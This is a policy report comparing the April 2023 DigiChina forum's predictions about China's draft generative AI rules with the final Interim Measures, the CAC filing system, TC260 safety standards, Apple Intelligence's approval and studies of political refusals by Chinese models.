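# What DigiChina's April 2023 forum predicted about China's generative AI rules, and what happened

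## The April 2023 draft and the forum's ten contributors

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, released draft rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The public had until 10 May to comment on the draft, titled Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the draft Measures). On 19 April DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of short comments on the draft by ten specialists. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures, on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

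DigiChina has published translations and analysis of Chinese policy documents since 2017, with major funding from the Ford Foundation. Its editor-in-chief, Graham Webster, asked the contributors what the draft meant for China's AI market, whether companies could offer compelling services while complying with it, and what it added to China's existing rules. Most of the answers mix a reading of the text with expectations about its effects.

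### The regulator and its earlier rules

The CAC belongs to both the Chinese state and the Communist Party. It grew out of the party's propaganda system, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The State Council, China's cabinet, set up a predecessor in 2011 to clean up the internet, and in 2014 put the reorganised agency in charge of online content. Later laws extended its remit to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University and one of the forum's contributors, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the party side gives the CAC more political clout than an ordinary ministry. Creemers added that the national office mostly writes rules and leaves the vast majority of enforcement to local offices, which vary in competence.

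By April 2023 the CAC had led the writing of two sets of binding rules on algorithms. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover software that selects and ranks what people see online. They also created the algorithm filing, a duty to submit details about an algorithm to the CAC. Under Article 24, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), companies whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people must report the algorithm's type, its field of use and their own assessment of it, among other details, within ten working days of launch. If the papers are complete, the CAC or a provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), companies must also disclose which datasets they trained the algorithm on, the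 public sees only a limited version of the filing, and some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

The filing has since become more than a notice after launch. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, describe the Chinese system as a condition of market access, because a company that fails to meet its requirements may be unable to deploy its product. Some local governments also pay companies whose filings succeed, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

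China's deep synthesis rules, in force since 10 January 2023, cover AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video. They mainly targeted deepfakes, but Article 23 lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among the technologies covered, so chatbots already fell under the rules (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). Companies had to check users' real identities, review user inputs and the system's outputs, label content that might mislead the public, and complete the algorithm filing. The rules contained little on training data beyond an instruction to manage it well, keep it secure and respect the law on personal information. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) records that, for both sets of rules, the CAC issued the draft alone and other ministries signed the final text. The generative AI rules followed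 the same pattern.

The CAC drafted new rules three months after its deep synthesis rules took effect, mostly because of when ChatGPT appeared. The CAC and its partner ministries had finalised the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot was unavailable in China, but people reached it through virtual private networks, and Chinese companies hurried to build their own. The search company Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 in a pre-recorded video that appeared to disappoint investors, according to Associated Press' *Baidu unveils ChatGPT-rival Ernie Bot; 650 companies sign up* (2023). SenseTime showed its SenseChat on 10 April. Alibaba unveiled Tongyi Qianwen on the day the draft came out, as DW's *Chinese tech giant Alibaba to release ChatGPT rival* (2023) reported.

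CAC officials judged the existing rules insufficient for these new products. Sheehan explains that labels make sense for a faked video but do less about the problems of text from a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. The deep synthesis rules also covered only services delivered over the internet, leaving out systems that run offline.

### What the draft required

Four of the forum's contributors (Creemers, Helen Toner, Zac Haluza and Seaton Huang) had also translated the draft, which appears in English and Chinese in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The draft has 21 articles, nine of which matter most for the forum's comments.

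Article 2 set the scope. In the English version, the rules cover the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, as well as services for the public in mainland China, so they would apply even to a laboratory that never releases anything. The Chinese sentence runs the two parts together and can also be read more narrowly, as applying only to those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noticed that the remaining articles were addressed to providers and so seemed to leave research out. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, could not tell whether "the public" meant only consumers or also business customers.

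Article 4 required generated content to reflect the "Socialist Core Values", the party's official statement of the values it promotes, and banned content including subversion of state power, incitement of separatism, obscenity and false information. Little of this was new for Chinese internet companies, but the article also required content to be "true and accurate". No developer could guarantee this, because language models produce text from patterns in their training data and have no built-in test of truth.

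The draft made providers responsible for generated content as if they had produced it themselves. Article 5 defined a provider as any organisation or person offering a generative AI service, including those who only offer access through an API, which lets one company's software use another company's model. Toner pointed to a practical difficulty with this rule, which would make a model's developer liable even for problems that arise from how a client company designs its app.

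Article 6 required a security assessment and the algorithm filing before launch. Both drew on existing rules, but the draft tightened them. The 2018 assessment rules, in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), let a company assess itself and send the report to local offices. The draft directed the assessment to the national CAC instead. The 2022 rules allowed the filing up to ten working days after launch, but the draft required it before launch. Article 6 also omitted the earlier limit to services that can sway opinion or mobilise people. It set no deadline for the CAC's decision and no standard for passing.

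The heaviest new demands concerned training data. Article 7 made providers responsible for the legality of their sources, barred material that infringes intellectual property, and required consent or another lawful basis for personal information. Providers also had to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Sheehan called this a potentially impossible standard for developers, who train large models on text from millions of websites.

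Three further articles dealt with running a service:

- Article 9 required users to give their real identity, as the deep synthesis rules already did.
- Article 15 gave providers three months to retrain a model, or take similar steps, so that it would not repeat prohibited content. Filtering the content out was not enough.
- Article 17 required providers to disclose, as regulators demanded, the source, scale, type and quality of their training data, their rules for human labelling, and their underlying algorithms.

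Article 20 set the penalties. Regulators were to apply the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information first. Where those laws didn't cover a violation, regulators could warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order corrections. If the provider refused or the case was serious, they were to suspend or end the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars. The recommendation algorithm rules contain the same range. A fine of that size is trivial for Baidu or Alibaba, but a suspension would hurt them. The existing laws also allow much larger fines, and the CAC used them in 2022 to fine the ride-hailing company DiDi 1.2 billion US dollars.

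### The contributors and their claims

The ten contributors wrote nine comments, because Luo and Dan wrote one together. Most contributors came from universities and think tanks, and four had held editorial posts at DigiChina. None listed a post at a Chinese AI developer. Toner disclosed a seat on OpenAI's board. This is relevant to the comment about Article 5 because OpenAI sells access to its models through an API.

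| Contributor | Post given in the forum | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and research grants at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | The data rules will most likely leave Chinese groups struggling to assemble large enough datasets. |
| Zac Haluza | Author, *Root Access*; Associate Editor, DigiChina | Generative AI could unlock China's market for software sold as an online service. |
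| Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan | Partner and Associate, Covington & Burling | The scope is unclear, and several duties could be hard for providers to meet in practice. |
| Matt Sheehan | Fellow, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Rules for single applications need constant rewriting, but reusable tools such as the algorithm filing speed up the work. |
| Seaton Huang | Research Associate, Council on Foreign Relations | Compliance will take extra staff or software, and it is unclear whether Chinese tools can match the success seen elsewhere. |
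| Kimball Chen | Student Editor, DigiChina | If it stays unrevised, the demand for true and accurate content may burden companies and affect product quality. |
| Rogier Creemers | Lecturer in Modern Chinese Studies, University of Leiden; Senior Editor, DigiChina | Chinese services will likely become more task-specific and closely tied to existing products. |
| Paul Triolo | Senior Associate, Center for Strategic and International Studies | Keyword censorship will not work on generative AI, so the CAC will push companies to make models' answers fit the state's political limits ("political alignment"). |
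| Caroline Meinhardt | Student Editor, DigiChina (Spring 2022) | The draft signals a crackdown on mass data collection, but how strictly the authorities can enforce it is uncertain. |

Most of the group expected the rules to make work harder for Chinese developers. Toner pointed to the supply of data, Chen to the demand for accuracy, and Triolo to the labour of censoring a system that can answer any question. Haluza and Creemers were more hopeful. Both thought companies would move towards industrial and administrative uses, where political content rarely comes up and the state offers support. The main disagreement was therefore over whether the rules would hold Chinese AI back or mainly change its direction.

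### How the comments can be judged

None of the contributors gave a probability or a date. They wrote "may", "could", "likely" and "unclear", which was reasonable a week after the draft appeared but makes their comments hard to check. Separating the comments into three kinds of statement helps.

Some of the contributors' claims are forecasts. Toner wrote that "most likely" the main effect of the data rules would be that Chinese groups "will struggle to assemble the enormous datasets" they needed to keep pace with foreign competitors. Toner also allowed that the rules might instead push Chinese teams to build better filtering tools and so give them an advantage, but clearly thought this less likely. Because a forecast like this includes both an outcome and a cause, it is *borne out* only if the outcome followed and evidence connects it to the rules. It is *partly borne out* if only some of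 it came true, or if the outcome followed but no evidence connects it to the rules. Otherwise it is *not borne out*.

Other statements are conditional. Chen's warning about the "true and accurate" clause begins "If enacted without revisions", but the CAC did revise the draft. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes it as significantly relaxed by July 2023. A conditional statement can be judged like any other forecast if its condition held; otherwise it is marked *condition unmet* and counts neither for nor against the contributor.

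The other forward-looking statements are questions. Toner, for example, thought it would be "interesting to see" whether the API clause survived the comment period, but did not predict whether it would. This report labels each question *answered* or *still open*.

Some comments fall between these kinds. Taken literally, Haluza's claim that generative AI "could very well" unlock a market would fit almost any outcome, so it makes more sense to treat it as a forecast that the market would grow, and to put less weight on the verdict. Toner's forecast about datasets implicitly applied only to rules as demanding as those in the draft. Comments that only described the text, such as Sheehan's that it covered almost the same applications as the deep synthesis rules, can be checked against the documents themselves. The other comments gave no dates, so this report checks them against the record up to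 late 2026.

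## Predictions about the final text, and the July 2023 Interim Measures

No contributor predicted that the CAC would soften the draft or that other ministries would sign the final rules with it. Several did leave room for changes. Toner asked a question about APIs, Chen gave a conditional warning, and Huang mentioned the hurdles companies would face "if these Measures are implemented". The July text is therefore more often useful for answering the contributors' questions than for checking their forecasts.

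The CAC rewrote most of the clauses that had worried the contributors. The table compares the operative words in DigiChina's translation of the draft with those in AGORA's translation of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The translations sometimes use different English words for the same Chinese word, such as "veracity" in the draft and "truth" in the final text.

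| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: "research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" | Art. 2: exempts bodies that "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public" |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: content "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4: "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content" |
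| Responsibility for output | Art. 5: "responsibility as the producer of the content generated by the product" | Art. 9: "responsibility as the producers of online information content" |
| Assessment and filing | Art. 6: all services for the public, before launch | Art. 17: only services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
| Training data | Art. 7: "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Art. 7: "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data" |
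| Correcting the model | Art. 15: prevent repeats "within three months" | Art. 14: "model optimization training to make corrections", with no deadline |
| Disclosure | Art. 17: "information that could influence users trust or choices" | Art. 19: explanations to departments "carrying out oversight inspections" |
| Penalties where existing laws are silent | Art. 20: warnings, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: warnings and suspension, no fine |

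### Who the rules cover

Article 2 resolves Toner's question about research by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the mainland public. Toner had also asked whether the CAC would add duties for the earlier stages of development, and it added this exemption instead. A laboratory that plans to launch a product still has to consider the rules during training, because Articles 7 and 8 govern how providers handle and label training data.

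The final text settles Luo and Dan's question about the meaning of "the public" for internal use, but not for sales to businesses. A bank that runs a model for its own staff is exempt, since the exemption names enterprises. A company that sells a model to banks is a harder case, because the text never defines "the public" and Article 22 counts organisations as well as individuals among the "users" of a service. Such a supplier cannot assume that the rules cover only services to consumers. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, point to an expert opinion on the CAC's own WeChat account that supported both internal use and supply of the technology between the kinds of organisation the exemption names. The opinion suggests how the regulator reads Article 2 but does not bind it. Even a supplier outside the Interim Measures may still face the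 deep synthesis rules, which, as Sun and Zeng note, apply whether the customers are individuals or companies.

The lawyers were also unsure whether the rules would bind foreign providers that do not target China. The draft had no article on foreign services, but this question is *answered* in Article 20 of the final text. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC is to have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which means blocking access. Sun and Zeng conclude that the rules apply to any service that people in mainland China can reach, wherever the company is. They connect the change to a trade in foreign accounts. ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered logins soon after its release. A company that turns Chinese users away could still argue that it provides nothing to the mainland, but it would gain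 little by winning, since the sanction would only cut off users it does not want.

Sheehan noted that the draft covered almost the same outputs as the deep synthesis rules, with "code" in place of "virtual scenes". The CAC then removed "code" from the list, which made the overlap even greater.

### APIs and the "producer" of content

The API clause survived in substance, which also answers Toner's other question. The CAC split the clause between Article 22, which defines providers to include those who offer generative AI "through programmable interfaces and other means", and Article 9, which makes providers responsible for content. Luo and Dan had read the draft as covering both the company that develops a model and the company that builds an app on it, and the new definition supports that reading. Both companies may therefore be responsible for the same output, and the rules do not specify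 how to divide that responsibility.

Article 9 adds a duty for providers to sign service agreements with registered users that set out each side's rights and obligations. Since a user can be an organisation, a developer could use the agreement to hold a client company to certain standards. Sun and Zeng caution that providers cannot use these agreements to shift all their liability, because Article 9 still holds providers responsible.

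The wording of Article 9 is also a good test of Creemers's claim that the draft was "unsurprising". Creemers argued that the CAC had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since 2014, citing their lists of prohibited content, liability for service providers and security requirements. On liability, the final text is closer to the older rules than the draft was. Sun and Zeng point out that the draft's term for providers, roughly "generated content producers", was new and undefined. The CAC replaced it with 网络信息内容生产者, "producers of online information content", a term from its 2019 general rules on online content, *网络信息内容生态治理规定*, which have a chapter on such producers. Article 4 of those rules requires producers to obey the law, follow "public order and good morals" and respect national interests, public interests and other people's rights (AppInChina, *Provisions on the Ecological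 Governance of Network Information Contents*).

The CAC kept the term "producer" but applied it to a different kind of company. In the 2019 rules, as Sun and Zeng explain, producers are the people or organisations that create, copy or publish content, while the platforms that carry it have separate duties. Someone who writes a social media post is therefore its producer, and the company that hosts it is the platform. But the CAC treats a chatbot company as the producer of the chatbot's answers, even though users prompt them. Creemers was right that the CAC would rely on familiar categories, but within them generative AI companies have more responsibility than platforms do.

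The other two examples need less qualification. Most of the content banned in Article 4 was also banned in earlier rules, and Article 17 relies on the existing algorithm filing. Creemers's claim is *borne out* for the parts of the text on content and security. It fits the detailed rules on training data less well, since the earlier rules had little on the subject.

### Accuracy, training data and disclosure

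The CAC revised the demand for "true and accurate" content, so the verdict on Chen's warning is *condition unmet*. Providers now have to take effective measures to make content more accurate, which they can do even if their models still make mistakes. Sun and Zeng describe this as a shift from obligations about outcomes to obligations about conduct.

A smaller change to Article 4 has a similar effect. The draft banned "false information", while the final text bans "fake and harmful information" among other content that laws and regulations prohibit. A chatbot that gave the wrong birth year for a poet would have violated the draft, but few people would call that harmful. Chen's second objection, that the CAC had not defined truth or accuracy, still applies, although it matters less now that providers only have to improve. The new clause also takes account of "the characteristics of the service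 type", which addresses Sheehan's point in the forum that it makes sense to demand accuracy from a chatbot but not from an image generator.

The CAC conceded much less on political content. It removed a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but added a ban on content that endangers national interests or harms the nation's image. It also extended Article 4 to cover users as well as providers.

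Toner and Meinhardt had both singled out the duty to "ensure" the quality of training data. The revised Article 7 requires only effective measures to improve it. Toner had based her forecast about datasets on "such demanding (and vague) rules". The final rules are about as vague but less demanding, so the forecast had lost part of its basis before they took effect.

Other parts of Article 7 did not change in developers' favour. The rule on personal information stayed almost the same and still requires consent or another legal basis. The CAC also added a requirement to use "foundational models" from lawful sources, which affects any company that builds on someone else's model. The change on intellectual property is harder to classify. The draft barred infringing content from the training data, whereas the final text bars providers from infringing other people's rights. This leaves more room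 to argue that training on a copyrighted text is not itself an infringement.

Meinhardt expected that providers would have to tell users about the sources and characteristics of their training data, and thought this could force "potentially unprecedented levels of data transparency". Article 17 of the draft supported that reading because it concerned information that could affect users' trust or choices. The prediction was *not borne out*. Under Article 19 of the final text, providers owe these explanations only to officials carrying out inspections, who must keep trade secrets confidential. Article 4 contains a general duty to increase transparency but doesn't list what to publish. The CAC also dropped a ban on profiling users from what they type, but added a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information.

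Sun and Zeng argue that disclosure to officials became stricter in one respect, because providers now have to hand over actual data and algorithms, where the draft required only descriptions. Article 19 is less definite than that. It requires "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance", which is probably standard wording, since nearly the same phrase appears in DigiChina's translation of the recommendation algorithm rules and AGORA's copy of the deep synthesis rules.

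### The deadline, identity checks and fines

Luo and Dan had listed the three-month deadline for retraining among the rules that could be hard to meet. The CAC dropped the deadline but kept retraining as an example of how to correct a model. The duty now applies only when a provider discovers illegal content, while the draft covered any content that broke the rules. Providers must now also report illegal content to the authorities.

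The CAC also deleted the clause requiring users to give their real identity, but this made little difference, because the deep synthesis rules still require identity checks.

Removing the fine mattered little to large companies, since the existing laws still apply. Removing termination was a bigger concession on paper, because for violations those laws do not cover, Article 21 now lets the authorities suspend a service but not end it permanently.

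### Why the CAC softened the draft

Documents support only part of the explanation. The order that opens *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the official Chinese text from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), records that the CAC approved the rules at a meeting on 23 May, six other agencies agreed to them, and the heads of all seven signed on 10 July. It does not record who requested each change.

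Companies and legal experts had criticised the draft in public. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry, and write that several changes "appear attributable" to such feedback. That inference is plausible because the CAC mostly rewrote the clauses that no developer could have met, and anyone who understood the technology would have objected to those. For the same reason, it is difficult to attribute any one change to a particular company or expert.

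The timetable makes the role of the formal comments harder to judge. The dates below come mainly from the official texts and Sheehan's history of the earlier rules. Zhong Lun's *China's Draft Legislation on Deep Synthesis Technologies* gives the date the comment period on deep synthesis ended, and Sidley's *Regulations on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) gives the date of the CAC's approval.

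| Rules | Draft released | Comments closed | CAC approval | Signing | Other agencies signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 26 September 2021 | 16 November 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 3 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 28 February 2022 | 3 November 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 2 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 23 May 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 6 |

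The generative AI rules took about three months from draft to signing, compared with four months for recommendation algorithms and ten for deep synthesis. Most of the time was saved between the close of public comments and the CAC's approval of the text, which took 13 days, compared with 51 days for recommendation algorithms and about eight months for deep synthesis. Officials had probably started revising before comments closed on 10 May, or else did much of the rewriting in the 48 days between the CAC's approval and the signing. Both are consistent with Sheehan's account of how China makes AI rules, in which the CAC consults experts and companies informally throughout the drafting and sends a revised text to the ministries again after the public has commented.

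The six agencies were the National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's economic planning body, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Sun and Zeng note that promoting AI is a task for the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, and not for the CAC. Several additions to the text match their work:

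- The draft's single article of support for innovation became three, covering chips, shared computing power and public training data, among other things.
- The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress joined the laws on which the rules rest.
- Article 16 names eight kinds of authority that are to manage generative AI within their own fields, where the draft had named only the CAC and unspecified "relevant" departments.

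This is good evidence that the other agencies helped shape the text. They may also have asked for lighter duties on companies, which would fit their interests, but this is an inference.

The evidence for worry about the economy is weaker. Sheehan writes that technological and economic shifts during these months were changing how the state weighed political security against AI development, and that the rules went through "bureaucratic wrangling". This judgement deserves some weight because Sheehan had spoken to advisers who worked on the recommendation algorithm rules, but it does not connect any particular clause to the economy.

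Technical standards may also have made it easier for officials to accept looser wording. According to Sun and Zeng, the national standards committee TC260 published plans for 48 standards between May and July 2023, three of them on generative AI. If officials expected those standards to supply the detail, they could leave it out of the rules.

### Whether the changes were foreseeable

It was easy to foresee that other agencies would sign the final text, because they had also signed both earlier sets of rules with the CAC. In January 2022, Webster wrote a list for DigiChina of what had changed in the final version of the first set, the recommendation algorithm rules, and the first item was "More bureaucracies at the table". Webster also suggested that a new clause against monopolies reflected the role of the market regulator, one of the new signatories. Toner and Creemers had worked with Webster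 on translating the draft of those rules. But Webster's questions to the forum were about the market and the content of the generative AI rules, which may be why nobody discussed how the CAC would finish them.

The earlier cases were less useful for predicting whether the CAC would soften the text. The CAC made the recommendation algorithm rules stricter overall. The draft, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), set fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, and the final version raised them to between 10,000 and 100,000. The CAC also added clauses on fake news, monopolies and older users. But it dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags and encouraged more transparent rankings instead of requiring them.

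The changes to the deep synthesis rules were mixed, but companies gained more than they lost. The draft, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), had its own fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which the CAC later removed. The draft also required prominent labels on all output from a list of services, while the final version required them only where content might confuse or mislead the public. But the CAC also added a ban on removing labels and gave regulators the power to halt new user registrations at risky services.

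The draft deep synthesis rules treated companies that supply the underlying technology as service providers, but the final rules put them in a separate category with fewer duties. The CAC did not repeat that distinction in 2023, so a forecaster who expected the same change for APIs would have been wrong. A different office may have been in charge. Sheehan believes that the CAC's legal bureau drafted both earlier sets of rules and its cybersecurity bureau drafted the one on generative AI.

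The accuracy requirement was a better basis for a forecast than these precedents. No company could meet it, so officials who wanted China to have chatbots would have to weaken it or leave it unenforced. Chen had explained this problem but did not predict either outcome.

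## Predictions about enforcement, and the record since August 2023

Four contributors made claims about how the rules would work in practice.

- Triolo doubted that the CAC's content officials had the technical skill to evaluate AI models. Triolo expected the rules to act at first mainly as a deterrent, pushing companies to find their own ways of achieving political alignment, and wrote that keyword censorship "will not work" on generative models.
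- Huang expected companies either to train on data that had already passed through China's censorship or to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- Meinhardt thought the rules gave the authorities a powerful lever for shutting down services over privacy violations, but was unsure how strictly they would enforce them.
- Sheehan expected the CAC to keep adding rules for new uses of AI and to reuse tools such as the algorithm filing.

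### How a service reaches the market

Public services that can sway opinion or mobilise people need a service filing (备案) with the CAC, in addition to the security assessment and algorithm filing in Article 17. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) describes the company's part of the work, and the CAC's notices describe the rest. A company with its own chatbot model goes through four steps:

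1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers, or hires an outside evaluator to do so.
2. It writes an assessment report. If the company did the testing itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the security and legal parts of the assessment must sign.
3. It applies through the local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing.
4. It displays the model's name and filing number in the product, and assesses the model again after each important update.

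If a company's application calls a model that already has a service filing, the company needs only a registration (登记) with the local office. One filed model can therefore support many applications.

The numbers have grown quickly. Sun and Zeng cite a report that 11 companies had received approval by 4 September 2023, though they could not tell whether the rules had required all of them to file. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 totals were calculated by subtracting the 2025 additions. The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

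| Date | Service filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 alone, 133 services completed the filing and 224 applications registered. The system can evidently handle many filings and registrations. But the totals count only successful ones, so they don't show how many companies failed or gave up, or how long the successful companies waited.

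### Apple's wait

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, shows how long a foreign company can take to reach the Chinese market:

- **June 2024:** Apple introduced the features. It could not release them in mainland China without an approved Chinese partner, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*.
- **31 March 2026:** Apple confirmed that it had fixed a fault that briefly let some users in China switch the features on. The service was still awaiting approval, as Ma (2026), in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*, reported.
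- **8 July 2026:** Apple completed the filing, according to Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026).
- **15 July 2026:** The CAC published the filing in a list of seven smartphone services. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes them as the first AI models for smartphones that the CAC had cleared.
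- **3 November 2026:** Apple released a test version for developers, as AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026) reported.
- **9 November 2026:** News came that Apple had extended the filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Apple planned a limited public launch of Apple Intelligence in China for December 2026, without the new AI version of Siri, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

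Twenty-five months passed between the announcement and the filing, but the CAC's review may not have taken that long, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners and adapt its software. To launch, Apple needed both the filing and permits from the industry ministry to add Alibaba's models to its phones.

Apple's Chinese rivals faced less delay. Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo were already offering generative AI on their phones when their services appeared on the same July list as Apple's. The list covers only models that run on the phone itself, according to the notice in Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The rivals' earlier features may have used filed models on remote servers, which could explain why they were available sooner.

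### The tests behind the filing

The Interim Measures did not set a pass mark for models. TC260 set one in its February 2024 document, and a national standard with similar tests took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, published the English version as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard's formal status is "recommended", but according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services that can sway public opinion.

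The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates the "Socialist Core Values", such as inciting subversion or harming the nation's image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

| What the company checks | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
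| Sources of training data | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content in any source |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
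| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

These tests are directly relevant to Triolo's claim about keywords. The standard's reference appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and related risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company should update the library at least weekly. Companies use keywords to filter training data, check what users type and sample the model's answers. For models that run on a phone, the standard also requires a module that checks the output with tools such as keyword libraries.

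Keywords therefore remain a basic part of the system, but they are not enough by themselves because a model can express a banned idea without using a banned word. So the standard adds question banks, further training of the model, and classification models trained to recognise types of content. Triolo's claim is *partly borne out*. The old method was insufficient, as Triolo expected, but companies kept it and added others. Triolo was also wrong to suggest that the authorities would have no way to monitor or block a chatbot's output.

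The limit on unnecessary refusals addresses another of Triolo's concerns, that heavy guardrails would make chatbots dull. The questions a general-purpose model should answer include some about China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a company should not be able to pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

Huang's forecast about methods is *borne out*, although companies did not have to choose between the two methods. The February 2024 document barred companies from training on information that Chinese law requires networks to block, which is close to what Huang called "pre-firewalled" data. The 2025 standard drops that clause from its data-source section. The standard allows foreign data if the company combines it reasonably with domestic data, but keeps the 5% limit. It also names reinforcement learning as one way to fix a model that gives unsafe answers.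 Huang was also right about the extra work, since companies need staff to monitor the service, and at least one reviewer must approve each item of safety training data.

Triolo's doubt about the CAC's capacity has largely been resolved for political content. The CAC did not need to do all the technical work itself. Companies can run their own assessments, and the organisations that drafted the standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the police ministry. Training data is harder to check. In its introduction to the translation, CSET says it is unclear whether the stricter requirements can be enforced, given the fierce competition and fast release of new models in China.

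### Political alignment in practice

The tests would mean little if Chinese models answered political questions the same way foreign ones do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media.

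When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Two further comparisons suggest that training data does not fully explain the gap. Refusals varied less between Chinese and English questions than between Chinese and American models, and the gap between the two groups of models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. The ChatGLM version was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused the least. But it is a single model that originated in a university, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish that regulation caused the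 refusals. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models more precisely, by keeping a political request the same and changing only the place it concerned. Chinese models refused much more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles China's censorship of social media, which earlier research found targets collective action more than criticism. But the models that refused most were not the hardest to trick into answering.

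Triolo's broader forecast, that the CAC would push companies towards political alignment, is *borne out*. The standard is evidence of that pressure, and the two studies found behaviour consistent with it. The resulting alignment is far from complete, but the standard allows for this, since a model can fail on up to one in ten of the sampled questions and still pass.

### Penalties and court cases

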